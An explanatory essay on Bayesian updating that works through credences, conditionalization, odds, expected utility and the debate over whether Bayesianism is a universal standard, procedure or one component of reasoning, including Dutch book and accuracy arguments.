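# Bayesian updating: a universal principle of rationality or one part of a larger system

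## Degrees of belief, updating and expected utility

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing degrees of belief in response to evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman and mathematician, and is central to statistics, the philosophy of science and the theory of rational choice. Some of its defenders hold that it sets the standard for all rational thought. Others think it is a good method for one kind of task that should be used alongside other methods.

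### Credences and probability

Beliefs vary in strength. A passenger may be certain that there is a train at nine, fairly confident that it will be on time and doubtful of finding a seat. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The possibilities to which a person assigns credence make up that person's *hypothesis space*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard setting, in which these possibilities are mutually exclusive and together cover every case, and a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true.

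Three axioms govern credences held at a single time:

1. No credence is less than 0.
2. The credence in the whole space of possibilities is 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Credences that satisfy the axioms are *coherent*. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain tomorrow and 0.30 in no rain is incoherent, since the two should add up to 1. The axioms constrain only how credences relate to one another, so credences of 0.75 and 0.25 satisfy them, and so do credences of 0.01 and 0.99.

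Often one wants to know how likely a hypothesis H would be if some piece of evidence E were true. This is a conditional credence, P(H | E), read "the credence in H given E". Provided that P(E) is not zero, the usual formula is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Bayes' theorem takes one more step. The same formula with the letters exchanged makes P(H and E) equal to P(E | H) × P(H), and putting that into the numerator gives

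P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The theorem is useful because P(E | H) is often easier to find than P(H | E). A laboratory can measure how often a test comes out positive among people who have a disease, but a doctor wants to know the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease.

### Supposing and learning

Suppose a workshop buys a pump, and one in a hundred pumps of that make has a hidden crack. An ultrasonic test triggers an alarm for 90 per cent of cracked pumps and 9 per cent of uncracked ones. Before the test, the owner's credences in the four possibilities should be those in the middle column below.

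| Possibility | Before the test | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, alarm | 0.0090 | 0.092 |
| Cracked, no alarm | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm | 0.0891 | 0.908 |
| Sound, no alarm | 0.9009 | 0 |

*Conditionalization*, another name for Bayesian updating, is the rule that the new credence in H after learning E is the old credence in H given E. The credence before the evidence is the *prior* and the credence after it is the *posterior*. When the alarm sounds, the owner applies the rule by first changing the table entry for every possibility the alarm rules out to zero. The remaining two entries add up to only 0.0981, so the owner divides each by 0.0981 to make them sum to 1. Their ratio does not change, so "sound, alarm" is still 9.9 times as probable as "cracked, alarm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the ratio should stay the same because both possibilities include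 the alarm, so the alarm alone gives no reason to favour one over the other.

Bayes' theorem and conditionalization are easily confused, but they differ, as the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967. The theorem follows from the axioms and relates credences that a person holds at one time. Before the test, the owner's credence that the pump is cracked, on the supposition of an alarm, is 0.092. Suppose the alarm sounds and the owner moves to 0.3 instead, adjusting every other credence to fit. The owner has broken no axiom, because both the earlier and the later credences are coherent and the axioms don't govern the relation between the two sets. Conditionalization is a further principle about change over time, and it needs its own argument.

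The rule also requires that E be everything relevant the person has learned and that its prior was above zero. After the update E has a credence of 1, which is often too high. If the owner heard the alarm through a wall and is only 80 per cent sure of it, plain conditionalization does not apply. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, which averages the credence in a crack given an alarm and the credence given no alarm, weighted by the owner's new credences that there was and was not an alarm. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.092 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 7 per cent.

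### The same update in odds

Updating is easier to do by hand, and perhaps easier to understand, with odds. Odds of 1:99 in favour of a crack mean one chance that the pump is cracked to ninety-nine that it is sound, which is a credence of 1/100 in a crack. In general, odds of a:b correspond to a credence of a/(a + b).

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. An alarm has a probability of 0.90 if the pump is cracked and 0.09 if it is sound, so its likelihood ratio is 10. The rule is then

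posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Prior odds of 1:99 become 10:99, and 10/109 is about 9 per cent, the figure already in the table. Many people expect a much higher number from a test that catches nine cracks in ten. Counting pumps shows why it is so low. Of 10,000 pumps, 100 have cracks, and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 are sound, but 891 of them set it off too. The alarm multiplies the odds of a crack by ten, but those odds were very low to begin with.

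The MIT lecture notes *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) work through a medical case with the same structure. A disease affects 0.5 per cent of people, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but the odds are still only about one to four, a probability of about 20 per cent.

The workshop then runs a second test, which uses dye and has the same error rates, and it also comes out positive. The odds of a crack rise from 10:99 to 100:99, which is a credence of about 50 per cent. A third result of the same strength would raise it to 91 per cent.

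Multiplying in this way is legitimate only if the results are independent *given each hypothesis*. Among cracked pumps, those that set off the first alarm must be no more likely than the rest to fail the dye test, and the same must hold among sound pumps. If the second "test" were a colleague rereading the first printout, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 9 per cent. A dice example from Orloff and Bloom shows how results can be independent given each hypothesis without being independent overall. A drawer holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone draws one at random and rolls a 7, then an 11. The first roll of any particular die has no influence on the second, but for an observer who does not know which die was drawn, the 7 rules out the two smallest dice and so makes an 11 about a third more probable.

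Likelihood ratios can also correct a first impression of which way evidence points. In an example Orloff and Bloom take from a textbook by David MacKay, two people left blood at a crime scene. One sample is type O, which 60 per cent of the local population has, and the other is type AB, which 1 per cent has. Oliver, a suspect, has type O. The blood is weak evidence in his favour, although the match seems to count against him. If he was there, the other person must have left the AB blood, which has a probability of 0.01. If two strangers were there, the probability of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio is 0.83, and a ratio below 1 counts in his favour. For a suspect with type AB, the same traces give a ratio of 50.

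### From belief to action

A credence of 9 per cent in a crack does not settle what to do about the pump. That depends as well on what is at stake. Decision theorists represent the stakes by *utilities*, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for the person choosing. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all the states the world might be in, of the credence in that state times the utility of what the act would bring about there:

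EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(act in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(act in state 2) + …

Expected utility theory is the view that one ought to choose an act with the greatest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue one's ends, whatever they are.

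Suppose replacing the pump costs £200, and a cracked pump left in service costs £1,000 when it bursts. For simplicity, we measure utility in pounds.

| Evidence so far | Credence in a crack | Expected utility of keeping | Expected utility of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | −10 | −200 |
| One alarm | 9% | −92 | −200 |
| Two alarms | 50% | −503 | −200 |

The owner does better to keep the pump after one alarm and to replace it after two. The switch comes at a credence of 20 per cent, where keeping and replacing the pump both have an expected cost of £200. The pump and the prices are the same in the second and third rows, so the choice changes only because updating changes the weights used to calculate expected cost.

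The same arithmetic shows how much evidence is worth. After the first alarm, keeping the pump without further testing has an expected cost of £92. Suppose the owner instead runs the dye test and replaces the pump only if the result is also positive. There is a 16 per cent chance of a positive result, in which case the owner spends £200. If the result is negative, there is still about a 1 per cent chance that the pump is cracked. The expected cost, before paying for the test, is about £42, so the test is worth buying at any price below about £50.

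All this can serve as a *decision procedure*, a method that someone could follow step by step from the information in hand to a choice. The owner lists the acts and the possible states, assigns priors, updates on each result as it comes in, works out the sum for each act and takes the act with the largest sum. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes both expected-value maximization and a "max-min" rule, which doesn't use credences. Under the max-min rule, the chooser looks at the worst outcome of each act and takes the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The owner would therefore replace the pump before any test, because the worst outcome would then be a loss of £200 rather than £1,000.

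A mechanic who had never heard of Bayes could make the same choices as in the table, on the same evidence and without doing any sums, by following a card on the workshop wall with the words "one alarm, keep; two alarms, replace". Similarly, conditionalization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, requires credences to change *as if* the person had gone through the zeroing and rescaling, so the person may reach the same result another way.

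### From Bayes to Simon

Bayes became famous for *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which he never published. After his death his friend Richard Price found it among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society, where it was read aloud in December 1763. The problem is to reason backwards from results to causes, using the number of times an event has happened and failed to happen to find the chance that its underlying probability lies between two given values. Earlier writers such as Abraham de Moivre had worked in the other direction, from a known probability to the likely run of results.

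Bayes defined probability through the value of a prospect. If a chance of receiving £100 is worth £25, the probability of receiving it is one quarter. He also distinguished supposing that an event happens from discovering that it has, two centuries before Hacking did. One proposition concerns the probability of a second event on the supposition that a first one happens. Another concerns the probability that the first event has happened once someone has discovered that the second one did, and Bayes supported it with a separate argument about what a person should pay to return to the position they held before the news. Price reports that Bayes was less sure of his starting assumption, that before any trials every value of the unknown probability is equally likely. Bayes thought that not everyone would find it reasonable, so he moved his reasons for it from the main argument to a note. Pierre-Simon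 Laplace later gave the principle the general form it still has.

The modern view of probability as a person's degree of belief took shape in the 1920s and 1930s. John Maynard Keynes had argued that probabilities are logical relations between propositions and that most of them have no numerical value. Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that a person's degrees of belief can be measured by the odds at which they would bet. Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently in Italy. Both connected the axioms of probability with avoiding bets that are certain to lose.

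Leonard Savage, an American statistician, joined this account of belief to an account of choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming credences or utilities, and laid down seven axioms for those preferences. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as though maximizing expected utility, for some assignment of credences and utilities. Economists adopted this as their standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

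In his paper, published the following year, Simon observed that the rational agent of economic theory has to know every possible outcome of every act, rank all the outcomes consistently and attach a definite probability to each. He found no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations when facing choices of any complexity. He wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power that living organisms have.

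## What it means to call a method universal

Simon's complaint was that people can't do the sums. How much that matters to Bayesians depends on what they claim for their rule. The mechanic with the card on the workshop wall does no sums either, yet makes the same choices as someone who does. People can hold at least four different views of why that is all right, or why it isn't:

- The *standard claim* is that Bayesian theory determines which credences are best given the evidence, whether or not anyone can compute them. The card is a good one because it leads to the choices that the best credences would lead to.
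- The *procedure claim* is that a rational agent should reason by carrying out Bayesian calculations. The mechanic should take the card down and do the sum.
- The *explanation claim* is that every successful way of reasoning succeeds because it approximates Bayesian updating. The card works because it tracks the sum, even if whoever wrote it had never heard of Bayes.
- The *component claim* is that Bayesian updating is right for one part of reasoning, inside a system whose other parts work differently. Updating is the way to weigh an alarm, but it takes something else to think of cracks in the first place, or to invent a test for them.

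Someone who calls Bayesian updating universal may mean the standard claim, the procedure claim or the explanation claim, and an argument for one can easily seem to support another.

The standard and component claims are compatible. The owner can believe that 9 per cent is the best credence after one alarm, and also that good mechanics think of possible faults through experience and hunches. The procedure and component claims conflict, because under the procedure claim all reasoning should consist of Bayesian calculation, and under the component claim only part of it should. The explanation claim is compatible with the component claim only if the other parts of the system, however differently they work, succeed because they resemble updating in some way. It does not follow from the standard claim, since a method might reach the best answers for an unrelated reason.

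### Standards and instructions

Moral philosophers had a similar argument about the version of utilitarianism in which an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could live by it. A bystander who stops to weigh the consequences of saving a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

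Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. The two are logically independent, so the failure of the procedure does not show that the account is false. In a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, Bales (1973) imagines a person in a burning building who starts calculating their own mass to find out whether a jump from the first floor would be fatal. That person will die in the flames, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless for dealing with the world.

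The article on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less drastic example. Total return determines how good an investment a stock is, yet the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund without estimating returns at all. The article also responds to the objection that a standard is useless if nobody consults it when acting. People can still use the standard to choose between procedures and to improve the ones they have.

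Separating standard from procedure protects the claim about the standard from Simon's complaint, but it doesn't show that the claim is true or worth having. Bales admits that "the right acts are those that have the property of rightness" would pass as an account of what makes acts right, though it is no use to anyone. A wide gap between standard and procedure is also uncomfortable, because someone could follow the recommended procedure faithfully and still count as having acted wrongly. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules and then give rules no role in what makes an act right.

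Psychologists who study judgement make a similar distinction. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, distinguishes normative models, which are standards for evaluating judgements, from descriptive models of how people actually think and prescriptive models for improving how they think. Most normative models in the field are not procedures. When people guess the populations of cities, for instance, the normative model is the list of correct figures. A prescriptive measure may help people without requiring them to calculate anything. People tend to accept the default option, so an employer can help new staff choose well by making a diversified portfolio the default pension.

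Baron warns that a normative model can be self-defeating if people treat it as prescriptive, because calculation takes time, and losing that time may reduce utility by more than the better answer increases it. But he thinks people can sometimes use the model when they decide, since a short version can save time by directing attention to what matters. For example, someone facing a decision that affects many people might just ask which option has the best outcome overall.

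The same distinction applies to logic. By the rule called *modus ponens*, q follows from "p" and "if p then q". Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that this rule isn't about belief, so it doesn't instruct anyone who believes the premises to believe q. Someone who believes both premises and then notices that q is absurd should probably give up one of the premises. Even when q is harmless, it may be too trivial to be worth storing in a finite memory. A matching rule for revising beliefs would therefore have many exceptions, although *modus ponens* has none. Harman also allows that someone who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs, and has no time to sort it out, may sometimes do best to leave it unresolved.

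Like logic, the axioms of probability do not determine which belief to revise. A person with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain has to change something to become coherent, but the axioms leave open which number to change. A version of Harman's point also applies to conditionalization, even though conditionalization relates earlier beliefs to later ones. A workshop owner who finds it incredible that a pump has a 9 per cent chance of being cracked after an alarm may come to doubt the maker's figure of one cracked pump in a hundred, and revise that instead. A strict Bayesian would answer that doubts about the figure belonged in the prior from the beginning. That is reasonable to ask of an ideal reasoner, but it is a lot to ask of a workshop owner. Harman thought that finite creatures can reason with probabilities only in very special cases, partly because the memory and computation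 required can grow exponentially.

### Laws and tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays shaped the online forum LessWrong, applied the distinction to Bayesian updating. His *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) starts from a Twitter exchange between two writers on rationality, David Chapman and Julia Galef. Chapman had defined rationalism as the belief in an ultimate criterion for judging whether thinking and acting are correct or optimal, and had called this a belief in "one weird trick". Galef thought the description inaccurate. In her view, one normative model is correct in theory, but no single rule can approximate it in practice, and people look for collections of tricks that bring them closer. Chapman answered that rationality is a bag of tricks, each more or less applicable in different situations. When Galef quoted a passage that used Baron's distinction between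 normative and prescriptive models, Chapman said it was new to him and "maybe key". But he suggested that they might really disagree about whether a norm is any good if nobody can meet it even in principle.

Yudkowsky explains the disagreement by saying that a person who thinks in terms of tools hears every statement about an optimal method as advice to use that method. He gives the example of a maze. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, but a walker at a junction usually can't tell which turn is on it. A walker with a poor memory can instead follow the left-hand rule, which means keeping one hand on the left wall while walking. This works whenever connected walls join the entrance to the exit.

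Now suppose the owner of the maze truthfully tells this walker that the right-hand turn is on the shortest path. The walker should still turn left, because departing from the rule even once could lead to a separate island of walls, which the walker would then circle forever. The best turn for this walker is therefore not on the shortest path. This is not a contradiction, because being short is a property of a path, and a method can only tend to produce short paths. Someone who thought about this difference might write a phone app that counts steps and draws a map, which would be an improvement because it would produce shorter paths.

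The maze illustrates the standard claim well but doesn't support the explanation claim. The left-hand rule gets people out because the walls are connected. It works without approximating the shortest route, and the route it takes may be many times longer. If reasoning is like that, some good methods of thinking may work for reasons that have little to do with how closely they resemble Bayesian updating.

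Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine from thermodynamics. No engine that works between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. The limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, at most half of the heat can become work. Nobody can build an engine that reaches the limit, and engineers spend much of their time thinking about other things, but the limit applies to their engines regardless. It can also tell them where to look for losses.

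Yudkowsky likewise prefers to treat the Bayesian ideal first as the fact that no other update has a higher expected score, and as a norm only for people who want a high expected score. Suppose the pump's owner incurs a penalty equal to the square of the difference between a credence that the pump is cracked and the truth, counted as 1 if it is cracked and 0 if it is sound. After one alarm, a credence of 9 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.083, and a credence of 30 per cent has one of 0.127. These penalties are the same whatever method produced the credence. Yudkowsky also appeals to theorems that connect incoherence with dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and are worse in at least one case.

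"Expected" here, however, means an average calculated from the owner's own prior and the test's error rates. If a third of the pumps had cracks, rather than one in a hundred, an owner who moved to 30 per cent would score better on average than one who moved to 9. The law therefore ranks ways of using a given prior but does not guarantee that the prior is a good one. Thermodynamics has no counterpart to this problem, because the Carnot limit depends on the temperatures rather than on anyone's opinion of them.

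Chapman's doubt is also more than a confusion between laws and tools. People normally think that someone ought to do a thing only if they can do it, so nobody is at fault for falling short of an impossible norm. Treating the norm as a fact about scores removes this difficulty but leaves another. Nobody can calculate the ideal credence that a particular war will break out next year, so nobody can measure how far a given opinion is from it. By contrast, an engineer can work out the Carnot limit from two thermometer readings. If the limit is 50 per cent, the engineer can tell that an engine with an efficiency of 35 per cent has reached seven tenths of what is possible. The owner of the maze can draw a map, and the ideal credence in the pump example is easy to find.

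In such cases only part of the standard is usable. If someone gives one candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning a contest and a rival 70 per cent, anyone can see the mistake without knowing the right figures, because the two chances add up to more than 100 per cent. Detecting such mistakes is some help, but much less than knowing the right figures would be.

Yudkowsky grants that people who think in laws have typical faults. They may mistake their current recipe for the ideal, or forget that if the shortest path has stairs, it isn't the best one for someone in a wheelchair. He recommends being able to think in both ways. According to LessWrong's definition of law-thinking, a toolbox-thinker can also use Bayes' theorem where it seems to help, without treating it as a standard for judging everything else.

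### Strong and weak Bayesianism

The best-known labels in this dispute are "strong" and "weak" Bayesianism. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against the strong kind in *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020), taking his definitions from a long June 2017 blog post by a pseudonymous critic, nostalgebraist. The post defines weak Bayesianism as the view that the Bayesian machinery is very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning, and strong Bayesianism as the view that it is the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive inference in general. On the strong view, the Bayesian machinery is what makes good thinking work, as aspirin is what makes willow bark work. The blogger thought the strong view "dead wrong" and the weak one possibly true, but wanted an explanation of the tools' power that did not depend on how Bayesian they are.

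Weak Bayesianism is close to the component claim, but it is about how often a tool is useful and doesn't describe the rest of the system. Strong Bayesianism combines the standard claim with the explanation claim, which the aspirin illustrates. The phrase "the single correct way to do" science could also suggest the procedure claim. Ngo's own gloss adds that the ideal should inform how people think about less capable agents. Some people accept the label. A LessWrong post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, presents a new uniqueness theorem as strengthening the case for strong Bayesianism. The post follows the tradition of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probability theory as the only viable extension of logic to degrees of certainty.

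### The table that is always right

Ngo's first argument uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block that is just a giant lookup table. In Ngo's version, someone has filled the table in advance with the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would be a strange way to understand intelligence, since it only looks up entries. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian reasoner is similar. To be sure of including the truth, it would have to consider every way the universe could be. To update, it would have to work out how each of those universes develops up to the moment of the new evidence, and no thinker does anything like that. He concludes that an idealized version of a process can be a different type of thing from the process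 itself.

This doesn't succeed as an objection to the standard claim. Baron's normative model for city populations is a list of correct answers, and it would be odd to complain that the list doesn't think. Anyone with Blockhead's table could use it to grade every other agent's decisions.

The argument weakens the explanation claim more. Blockhead and a brilliant strategist would make the same moves, but Blockhead's table would not explain how the strategist found them. Likewise, if a method gives the same answers as an ideal Bayesian, that does not show that it works by approximating one. The Bayesian ideal does have an advantage over the table, which has no structure to learn from, whereas the rule for updating odds fits on one line and covers cases that nobody has listed. Whether real thinkers succeed by following that structure has to be established case by case.

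Ngo first quoted a sentence in which Yudkowsky claimed that a method succeeds exactly to the extent that it resembles the ideal Bayesian calculation, and fails because of the differences. When a commenter objected that the post had not rebutted this claim, Ngo agreed and replaced the sentence with another, according to which the failures and successes of any approximation "will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". The second claim is weaker, because probability theory can explain how often a badly reasoned guess will be right even if the guess doesn't approximate the Bayesian calculation.

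Another commenter mocked the idea that people can learn little from an operation that matches the real one only in an infinite limit. By that reasoning, they wrote, scientists should give up linear approximations, thermodynamics and the usual analysis of how long algorithms take to run. Ngo replied that he had no general rule for telling useful idealizations from useless ones. But he thought that where nobody has yet found abstractions that tests show to work well, people tend to overrate the mathematics they have, because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress. A further comment pointed out that limits are sometimes misleading, because the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical at any size people use. Relying on an infinite limit therefore seems to be no objection in itself, but tests would have to show that the Bayesian ideal is useful, as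 they did for thermodynamics.

### Trying to be more like an ideal Bayesian

Ngo's second argument is a dialogue in which Bob, a Bayesian, concedes that nobody can be an ideal reasoner but recommends trying to be more like one. Alice takes him literally. An ideal Bayesian has already absorbed all past evidence, so she proposes to disregard all the evidence she has seen so far that Bayesian methods succeed. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she will spend time considering whether a demon is deceiving her. It is certain of the evidence it conditions on, so perhaps she should be certain of hers. It gains nothing by making predictions before a test, so she will stop making them.

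Bob rejects all of this. He says that far-fetched hypotheses waste limited time, and that people need to predict in advance because otherwise they fit their theories to the results. His advice comes down to updating often, treating degrees of belief as probabilities and starting from base rates. Alice observes that statisticians of the rival frequentist school, who define probability by long-run frequency, also favour base rates. *What Bayesianism taught me* quotes an earlier, similar complaint from Chapman that popular Bayesianism amounts to telling people not to be so sure of their beliefs, which is common sense and needs no formula. Ngo concludes that each piece of advice should be judged on its own merits, not justified by proofs about an ideal.

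Alice makes the mistake that Yudkowsky warned about in his maze example. She copies single features of the ideal into a mind that lacks the rest, like a walker who abandons the left-hand rule for one turn. So a defender of the standard claim can accept the whole dialogue. The dialogue is a bigger problem for Bob, who promised that trying to be more like the ideal would improve Alice's beliefs. He needs some other way to judge which features to copy. Whether moving closer to an ideal generally helps is a separate question.

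Several commenters thought Ngo had asked too much of the ideal. One returned to the Carnot engine and argued that writing thermodynamic equations on the casing won't make an engine more efficient, but a good engine designer knows them. Similarly, a book on optics doesn't improve anyone's eyesight, but a person who knows some optics can work out that a line that looks bent is straight. Ngo also objected that Bayesianism as an ideal of rationality could not be falsified. The reply was that any method would falsify it by outperforming the ideal in a case where someone can calculate what the ideal would do. That is a fair test of the standard claim, but it leaves out the hard cases that made Chapman doubtful, where no one can do the calculation.

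The most concrete reply came from an engineer who had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. Part of the program weighed two probabilities against each other, each raised to a power. Colleagues had fitted the two powers to data separately and got different values. The engineer recognized the calculation as a prior combined with a likelihood ratio and saw no good reason for the powers to differ. The data used to test the program turned out to overlap with the data used to fit it, so the apparent improvement wasn't real. The team corrected the test, made the two powers equal, and got better results overall.

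This is one person's account of their own success, and anyone who had checked the test data could have found the fault without Bayes. But the theory made the engineer suspicious enough to look. The team settled on equal powers, though not the powers of 1 that a strict application of Bayes' theorem would require. So even here the theory helped find a fault, and the team used the data to choose the final design.

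## Arguments that every rational agent must be Bayesian

Practical successes, such as an engineer using Bayes' theorem to find a fault in a grammar checker, can't show that every rational agent must update by it. Since the 1920s, philosophers and mathematicians have looked for a general proof. Some have tried to show that anyone who breaks the Bayesian rules will accept bets that are certain to lose, or will hold less accurate beliefs than they could have. Others start from axioms about plausibility or preference, or compare the performance of statistical methods.

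### Bets that lose whatever happens

The oldest argument goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Suppose someone's credence is 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. A bookmaker offers them one ticket for $75 that pays $100 if A is true, and another for $30 that pays $100 if A is false. At those credences both prices look fair, so the person buys both tickets. Exactly one will pay, so the person has spent $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whether A is true or not. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

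The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the Dutch book argument in three premises. First, a person's credences determine which bets the person should find acceptable. Second, if the credences break the axioms of probability, some set of acceptable bets is certain to lose. Third, nobody should be open to a certain loss. The second premise is a theorem. The argument also needs the converse of that theorem, because obeying the axioms would be no advantage if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to a certain loss. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss when the prices obey the axioms.

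The other two premises are easier to doubt. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may rightly refuse a bet on something they are confident of, so betting behaviour doesn't always reflect credences. An incoherent person can also avoid the loss by staying away from bookmakers, and might even profit. If the bookmaker foolishly buys the two tickets from them for $105, they gain $5 for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that this seems to yield a parallel argument *for* being incoherent, which he calls a "Czech book". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains his solution, which is to let people accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. A coherent person would then be happy to sell the tickets for $105 too, so incoherence exposes people to a sure loss without giving them any special opportunity for a sure gain.

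A better interpretation, which seems close to what Ramsey had in mind, treats the bets as a sign of a fault in the person's opinions. The two tickets together are worth exactly $100 in every possible case, yet the person values them at $105. They price the same thing differently depending on how it is described, and that is a fault even if they never bet.

On this interpretation, the argument supports part of the standard claim, since credences with such a fault can't be the best ones. But a credence of 0.01 in A and 0.99 in not-A also avoids the fault, however much evidence there is for A. The argument doesn't support the procedure claim, because a bettor whose prices happen to be coherent is as safe as one who calculates them.

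### A plan that is certain to lose

These bets all take place at one time, so they don't bear on updating. David Lewis devised an argument that does, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E, but plans to adopt a credence of only 0.6 in H after learning E. The bookmaker sells this person an $80 ticket that pays $100 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The person also bets $10 at even odds that E is true. If E is true, their credence in H becomes 0.6 as planned, and they are willing to sell the ticket back for $60.

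| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | bought for $80, sold back for $60: −$20 | refunded: $0 |
| Side bet on E | +$10 | −$10 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

Without the side bet, the person would lose $20 if E were true and nothing if it were false. The side bet makes the loss the same in both cases. In general, the certain loss is the stake times the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one, times the credence in E. Here that is $100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $10. If the planned credence is too high rather than too low, the bookmaker buys the ticket first and sells it back later, while the person still bets on E.

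The argument is limited because the bookmaker has to know in advance which way the person will depart from conditionalization, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989. Suppose the person has no plan and ends up at 0.9 after learning E. They sell the ticket back for $90 and come out $20 ahead, although they would have lost $10 if E had been false. So Lewis's argument counts against *planning* to update in some other way, but not against someone who departs from the rule without having made a plan.

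Defenders can reply that having no plan is a poor way to escape. Without some idea of how to respond to the dye test, the pump's owner could not have worked out what the test was worth. But even someone who plans to conditionalize needs a reason to keep to the plan when the evidence arrives, and the bets don't supply one.

The argument also assumes that the plan fixes a single new credence for each piece of evidence. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, calls this assumption Deterministic Updating and finds it in the standard versions of all the arguments for conditionalization that he examines. Someone who plans to toss a coin on learning E, and adopt a credence of 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the result, violates conditionalization either way, but the bookmaker can't tell in advance which side of the bets to take.

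Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* examines a further assumption, that the things a person might learn exclude one another. The assumption fails in a television game where a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door and shows that it isn't there. The contestant will learn either "not door 2" or "not door 3", which can both be true. Conditionalizing on either raises the credence in door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket that pays $100 if the prize is behind door 1 from the contestant for $33 and later sell it back for $50, so here the conditionalizer is certain to lose $17 whatever the host does. The usual remedy is to condition on everything the contestant learned, including which door the host chose to open. The credence in door 1 then stays at 1/3, if the host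 picks at random when neither of the other doors has the prize.

Perhaps the most awkward objection is that the same method of argument would also condemn people who are rational. William Talbott imagined a woman who had spaghetti for dinner last night and is 99 per cent sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner, so her credence will then be 0.1. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if she had spaghetti last night, then buy it back a year later for $10. She faces a predictable loss of $89, but she isn't irrational now, and it would be absurd for her to lower her credence today to match. R. A. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that only reveal justified doubts about one's future self. That seems right, but it means that a certain loss over time doesn't show irrationality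 unless the loss comes from an inconsistency, and it is still debatable how far a plan to violate conditionalization is inconsistent.

### Arguments from accuracy

Many philosophers were also unhappy that an argument about belief depended on money. In 1998, James Joyce offered an argument based on accuracy instead of betting. It judges credences by how close they come to 1 for true propositions and to 0 for false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that this approach considers only the epistemic value of a state of belief, not the choices it leads to.

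A common measure is the Brier score, the squared penalty used earlier for credences about the pump. Credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A incur a total penalty of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Lowering both by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the penalties to 0.15125 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, so the original pair is dominated. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences is dominated in this way, for a range of measures including this one, and later work showed that no coherent set is dominated.

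The improvement in the example is tiny. If A is true, the incoherent pair is far more accurate than coherent credences of 0.4 and 0.6, which have a penalty of 0.72. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee that a person's credences are close to the truth, or even that they are closer than an incoherent person's.

The result also depends on the measure. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth instead of its square. The incoherent and coherent pairs then both score 0.55 if A is true and 1.45 if it is false. No pair of credences in A and not-A dominates any other on that measure. Defenders reject it because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A, for example, would expect a lower penalty by moving to 1. Defenders therefore require a measure to be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects their own to do better than any others. This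 requirement is plausible, but a critic may feel that it favours coherent credences from the start.

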